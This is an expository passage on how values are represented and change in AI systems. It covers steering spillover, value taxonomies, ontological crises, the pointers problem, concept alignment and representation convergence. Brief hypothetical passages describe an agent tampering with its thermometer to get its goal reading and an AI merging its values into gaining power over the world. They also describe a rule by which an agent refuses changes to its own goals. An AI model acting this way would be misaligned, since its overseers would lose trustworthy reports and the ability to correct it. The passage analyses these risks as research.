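The similarities also helped predict how firmly a model keeps to its training. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then gave each model a conversation in which it appeared to have written a reply that violated one of its values, and the user asked for more. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between descriptions had no significant relationship with how often models returned to their values.

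### Values that move together under steering

Overlapping vectors offer a partial explanation of why values move together. Suppose the vectors for benevolence and universalism have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Adding one unit of benevolence then also moves the activations half a unit towards universalism. To raise benevolence alone, a designer has to solve

x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.5x + y = 0

for the amounts x of benevolence and y of universalism. The answer is to add 4/3 units of benevolence and subtract 2/3 of a unit of universalism. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of correction to several values at once. It reduces the leakage between values but cannot remove effects that arise elsewhere in the model.

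Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured which values change together in language models, without using vectors. They steered four models by adding two, four or eight example decisions to the prompt, and for one model they also tried fine-tuning. The models judged actions in everyday scenarios before and after steering. For each pair of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers calculated whether changes in one went with changes in the other across scenarios. Conformity, tradition and security often had the strongest connections with other values, and some strong connections linked values that are far apart on Schwartz's circle.

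In one example, a model described volunteering at a crowded health fair and offering to watch children so that parents could keep their appointments. After steering to suppress power as a value, it described waiting quietly while families managed on their own. This case illustrates the problem, but the researchers selected it because the change was large, so it doesn't show how common such effects are.

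The overall scores are weaker evidence. The researchers define the tax on the whole system as

‖R‖ / √10

where R is the table of correlations between the ten values and ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all the values changed independently, R would still contain ten 1s, because each value correlates perfectly with itself, and the score would be 1. But the reported scores for prompting range from 0.09 to 0.15, so Chen and Shen presumably left those entries out. In that case, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two different values. They do not compare this with shuffled data, which would show how much apparent movement arises by chance. The score also barely changed with the strength of steering. It was 0.13 when steering Gemini on hedonism produced a gain of 0.83, and 0.12 when steering GPT-4o-mini on stimulation moved it 0.14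 in the wrong direction.

The two steering studies also use different standards of success. Abootorabi and colleagues consider steering more successful if increasing benevolence also increases universalism, because the two values are neighbours on the circle. Chen and Shen treat any joint movement as a drawback, whether its effects are good or bad, because the designer did not ask for it. To choose between these standards, a designer has to decide which values should move together.

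### Categories built from words

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, collected values from actual use. From 700,000 conversations with Claude in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A language model labelled the values Claude expressed in each conversation, using one to four words per value, which produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Others depended on the topic, such as "healthy boundaries", which was especially common in relationship advice.

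A program used a text-comparison model to convert the values into vectors, then grouped similar values, first into 266 small groups, then into 26 larger ones, and finally into five: practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal. The result is a value taxonomy like those Osman and d'Inverno draw by hand, but it has no measurable properties or weights. It also separates uses of a word that a smaller list would merge, such as a patient's autonomy and a learner's autonomy.

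The labels describe the values a response expresses, not the model's own values. If a user asks for a prayer, for example, religious devotion shapes the reply, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether to attribute that value to the AI.

Liu and colleagues regrouped the same 266 values by their value vectors and found four clusters, which they named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. They then checked how well different taxonomies group values with similar spillover. On a scale where random groups average 0, their four clusters scored 2.61, LitmusValues scored 1.62 and the taxonomy from *Values in the Wild* scored 0.95. LitmusValues uses a language model to sort values into 16 categories based on theories of human values, so theory may be a better guide to spillover than wording alone.

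The boundaries between the new clusters are not very stable. The similarities among the 266 values correlated at 0.82 between two models, but the clusters computed from them agreed at only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Small differences in similarity can move many values into a different cluster, so a designer should trust the similarities more than the clusters.

### Edges for meaning and edges for behaviour

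Designers of hand-built graphs usually connect values based on what the words mean. These results suggest that such connections may be a poor guide to how a language model behaves after training. The correlation of 0.05 comes from an automatic comparison of short descriptions, so it does not prove that every hand-drawn graph would fail. An expert might foresee side effects that the automatic comparison missed, but Liu and colleagues did not test human predictions.

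Training a care robot's language model to respect a patient's refusals might also make the robot less willing to warn her that skipping a pill is dangerous, even if the designers' value graph has no edge between autonomy and honesty. The designers can find out only by testing the robot's honesty before and after the training. To record the result in the graph, they need an edge with a direction, a strength and a note of the training method. This edge should not replace the edges for meaning, because reciprocity is still a kind of fairness even if training a model on reciprocity does nothing for other kinds of fairness. A priority graph records which value a model puts first in a conflict, and designers cannot work that out from similarity or spillover.

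How a language model represents moral value does not establish what moral value is. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes language models that confuse moral goodness with grammatical correctness or economic worth. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the confusion with grammar in all 11 models that had shown it, and the confusion with economic worth in 15 of 19. We treat the original ratings as errors because we already distinguish grammatical correctness from moral goodness. We need the same kind of independent judgment when a model's arrangement seems plausible. If its vectors for obedience and virtue nearly coincide, it may have learned from writers who admired obedience, and measuring the model cannot show whether they were right to admire it.

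## When concepts change or are not shared

When a designer gives "autonomy" a weight of 0.6, that weight applies to the concept as the designer understands it at the time. If the concept is later revised, split or dropped, someone has to decide what to do with the weight.

Doctors have revised the concept of death. They once treated a stopped heart as death, but a ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has irreversibly stopped working, and many legal systems now count such a patient as dead. A machine that assigns a weight to keeping patients alive needs a way to determine whether a weight set under the old concept applies to this patient.

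Splitting a concept can change a verdict through arithmetic alone. In the care robot's original table, health contributed 0.4 to a reminder's total and autonomy contributed −0.3, for a total of +0.1. Suppose the designer splits autonomy into "making one's own decisions" and "managing without help". If both new concepts inherit the old weight and score, the total includes the −0.3 twice and falls to −0.2, so the robot stays silent. If they split the old weight evenly, with a weight of 0.3 each, the total is still +0.1.

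Dropping a concept does little harm if people valued the thing only as a means. Physicians used to want the four humours balanced for the sake of health, and they still valued health after medicine abandoned the humours. But if people valued the thing for its own sake, no such purpose remains when the concept is dropped.

### An agent that outgrows its model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that replaces the model of the world in which its goal is defined. In one example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything.

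An agent could avoid such a crisis if its goal were to get certain sensor readings, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent whose only goal was a certain temperature reading could tamper with its thermometer.

He instead translates the goal, using simple models with a finite number of states. Each model has a table Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. It also has a table A, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The translation uses a map φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse.

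A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model to imitate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, work out the effect there, and translate the result back. The program searches for the maps that make such detours as accurate as possible, which means minimising

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

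The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the predicted probabilities q match the true ones p and grows as they differ. (The published formula has an extra map in each sensor term, so the tables do not fit together. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in the text.)

The agent then values each new state s at the average value of the old states t that it translates into:

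U₁(s) = Σ φ(t, s) · U₀(t)

### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map his program found and the values that follow from it. The last two columns are illustrative and concern a different agent, which originally gained one unit of value for each step to the right.

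| New square | Old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each old step counted 1 | Evenly spaced alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The goal of de Blanc's agent is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The other agent's choice can depend on how the values are spaced, and nothing in the old goal determines which spacing is right. Suppose this agent is in square 2 and each step uses 0.7 units of energy. Walking to the right end takes three steps and uses 2.1 units. Under de Blanc's map the walk gains only 2, so the agent stays where it is. With evenly spaced values the walk gains 2.25, so the agent goes.

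De Blanc remarks that an agent can nearly recover its original information after translating in both directions. This holds for the ends of the corridor, but the middle square translates back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. Predictions also become less accurate. If the agent moves right from the middle square, it should be in square 4, but going through the old model gives that outcome a probability of 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50.

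The search also ended in several local optima (maps that no small change could improve), and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why he chose this divergence, which gives a different result if p and q are swapped. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

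Even with a better search, the agent could end up with the wrong goal. Suppose it wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads. Both models have one state for heads and one for tails, and the coin never moves or affects a sensor. A map from heads to heads makes every detour perfectly accurate, but so does a map from heads to tails. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states, so the agent could end up wanting tails.

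### Caring about ghosts

The coin is a hidden variable, something in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most human values concern hidden variables. Our senses receive light and sound, but we care about trees and other people's happiness. We want our friends to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are.

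An AI that learned only from people's judgements could miss this difference. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in its news reports, but they may not notice a genocide that never made the news. The AI could conclude that they want mass killings hidden.

Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what corresponds, in the world or in another agent's model, to the hidden variables a person cares about. Sometimes nothing does. Suppose a woman wants ghosts to be happy, and an AI with a better model of the world is trying to help her. If the AI uses her model, it will make bad predictions and spend effort on pleasing ghosts, but its own model contains nothing that her value refers to.

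If ghosts play a small part in her life, the AI can ignore them and serve her other values. The case is harder if she is honest and hard-working because she thinks this pleases the ghosts of her ancestors. After learning that ghosts don't exist, she might still value honesty for its own sake, or she might find that she valued it only as a way to please them. Her past behaviour fits both possibilities, and she may not know which is true. She also might not want anyone to treat her first reaction to learning this as her considered view.

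Some concepts change without disappearing. Many psychologists regard depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, rather than the effects of a single hidden condition. An AI that modelled only the symptoms could still help someone who wants to be free of depression, and she could come to trust its judgement over her own, as she might trust a good psychiatrist. But if the AI only convinced her that she had recovered, it would not give her what she wanted.

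### Mistaking ignorance for preference

A learner can misjudge someone's values even if the two disagree about only one ordinary fact. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

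Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake because it assumes that people plan with an accurate model of their surroundings. Rane and colleagues' alternative infers the person's rewards R and her simplified model T̃ together from her path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice makes three trips. She goes to the bakery once, when it is on an open street, and to the restaurant twice, when the bakery is in a courtyard. If she follows her best plan 95% of the time, the four possible explanations give these trips the following probabilities (the numbers are illustrative):

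| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

If all four explanations were equally likely at the start, the chance that she prefers the bakery is now about 90%. An observer who considers only the rows marked "yes" puts it at 5%.

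Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers did not notice gaps in the walls. The standard method was confident and wrong about a walker who could not reach the preferred goal without using a gap, while the joint method was right. They also cite an upper limit, from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues, on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the person's model:

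γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the largest mismatch between the real maze and the person's model of it, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, a mismatch of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly identified the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.970) than with the standard one (0.757), but each correlation is based on only four data points. The researchers also told participants that some walkers might overlook the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can use such information, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

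The joint method had similar help, because its designers told it which feature walkers might misunderstand. Nobody has a complete list of possible misunderstandings of moral concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that humans and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values. The maze supports a narrower claim, since everyone involved could easily have understood what a gap was.

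### Do good models arrive at the same concepts?

One reply to the pointers problem is that agents who model the same world well tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

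- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant portions of the gas, you can determine the temperature from either one, and the portions have nothing else in common. Bob's hidden variables must account for everything the two portions share, so they must include the temperature, whatever he calls it.

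Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so to be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice must choose a variable that can be worked out from either one.

The theorem is little help with ghosts. If their moods affect nothing, no observation can reveal them. If the believer expects ghosts to rattle the windows, she and the AI make different predictions. A friend's happiness is an intermediate case. It would be a natural latent if her face and her voice each revealed it reliably, but people can hide how they feel. The theorem allows for some error, though its guarantee weakens as the error grows.

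Whether real models share concepts is an empirical question. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

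Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Larger models have longer lists of activations and more layers to compare, and both raise similarity scores even for unrelated data. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recorded the scores that arose by chance, and used them to rescale the real scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities among the inputs. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that checks only whether two models give each input the same nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together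 but not on how far apart things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared each pair of models at their best-matching layers, and Shi and colleagues show that correcting such a maximum can itself remove a trend. For one model family, the correction turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The trend kept its direction when they compared middle layers or last layers instead. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall arrangement.

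In a weighted network of values, if models agree only on neighbours, one model might recognise another's examples of cruelty but disagree about how much worse one act is than another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues, on philosophical grounds, that similar representations may reflect spurious correlations and do not establish that two models represent the same thing.

Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 language models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts. The best models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.37, while people's answers correlated with each other at about 0.92. The models resembled one another, perhaps because they had learned from overlapping text. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong,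 Shao and Feng (2026) recorded brain activity in storytellers and their listeners. Language models captured much of the meaning shared across the brains, but only part of its social and emotional content, which matters most for values.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) tested a language model on 25 morally sensitive concepts. For 22 of them, the model was closer to people, on average, than people were to each other. This seems more encouraging, but an average of many people's views would have the same property, since individuals usually differ less from the average than from one another. People also varied about 3.4 times as much as the model did. A model like this may suit a typical user and still misrepresent someone with an unusual concept of, say, suicide. That was the one concept on which the model was further from people than they were from each other.

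Sarah Constantin thinks the best concepts depend on what an agent wants to do with them. For example, people surrounded by synthetic dyes have more use for a large colour vocabulary than their ancestors had. If she is right, convergence may be limited, because two agents with different goals could model the same world well and still divide it into different concepts.

### Judging new concepts by present values

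In Constantin's scheme, which adds up the values of all active concepts, changing the concepts also changes the values. Nobody can give priority to civil rights without having the concept. She therefore treats adopting or dropping a concept as an action like any other. The agent uses its current concepts to predict what it would do after the change, and uses its current values to judge the results. It makes the change only if it prefers those results.

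Her main example is a pill that turns people into sociopaths. Someone who took it would find concern for others annoying and be glad to be rid of it. But before taking it, she cares about other people and does not want to lose that concern, so she refuses the pill. The rule also protects a machine from "improvements" that would change its goals into ones its designers would find horrifying.

The same rule would have blocked some changes that we now count as moral progress. A slaveholder whose concepts class the people he enslaves as property might consider adopting the concept of a universal right to freedom, and predict that he would then free them and lose most of his wealth. If his wealth is worth 10 to him now and would be worth 2 afterwards, he would keep his old concepts, because the freedom of the people he enslaves has no value under them.

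Constantin could answer that a person's present values often give them reason to change. If the slaveholder already thinks it wrong to break up families, and comes to see that enslaved families suffer as his own would, his existing values count against what he is doing. Many abolitionists made this kind of appeal to Christian beliefs that slaveholders professed. This answer works only for people who already have some relevant value.

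Abandoning the rule would be risky, however. A reformed slaveholder and someone who has taken the pill both approve of how they changed, so an agent needs some test other than approval after the fact to tell which change was an improvement.

### Values under better concepts

In *Science-informed normativity*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines moral progress as restating one's values, in any reasonable way, in terms of a better set of concepts. "Better" here mostly means better at explaining the world, as when bacteria replaced curses in explanations of disease. Ngo asks how far people's values would converge if their concepts kept improving. He suggests that strong convergence would support moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and that strong divergence would count against it.

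One of his examples suggests that values might converge. An egoist cares only about his own pleasure, while a utilitarian cares about everyone's. The philosopher Derek Parfit then persuades them both that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change, but the egoist no longer has a single "future self" to favour, and a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about people who are partly him.

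However, people who start with nearly the same value can come to disagree after adopting the same new concept. For example, two people make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and both come to see the mind as a group of parts that want different things. One continues to object only to coercion between people. The other decides that it is also coercion when guilt forces the rest of the mind to comply, and begins to give conscience less control.

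Ngo's definition counts both of these responses as progress if they are reasonable, and he acknowledges that much depends on the word "reasonable". For example, he considers it irrational to stop believing in souls but still value people's souls. However, standards of rationality may also change as concepts improve. He is more optimistic that these standards will converge than that moral values will.

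His account explains the slaveholder's reform if slavery depended on false beliefs about the people he enslaved. It explains less if the slaveholder fully understood their suffering and did not care. The concept of a universal right to freedom might not improve any of his predictions, so it would not clearly count as a better concept in the scientific sense.

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes another way values change. An agent may come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Concern for one's family and neighbours can grow into concern for everyone. Utilitarianism is his clearest example, because it reduces many moral intuitions to the single aim of maximising welfare.

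Such a change balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving the values and goals an agent already has. Constantin's rule favours conservatism, so an agent that followed it would simplify its values only if it already wanted them to be simpler. An agent with a strong preference for simplicity may instead discard values it holds. For example, many people object to eating the dead even if the dead person had consented, but someone who had reduced morality to preventing harm would have no reason to object. Observations can show that a simple scientific theory is wrong, but the main evidence against a simple ethical theory is the intuitions it would replace, which its supporters can dismiss as errors.

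Values can also become narrower. Someone who starts out wanting to do good in general may end up caring mostly about one cause. Similarly, an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources might come to value only money if money is the only resource available later in its training.

Ngo presents all this as a framework and reports no experiments. He worries mainly that AI systems will systematize their values in ways nobody intended. A system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might combine them into the single aim of gaining power over the world. That aim is simpler than the values it replaces and covers all of them, so it fits his definition of systematization just as well as concern for all of humanity does.
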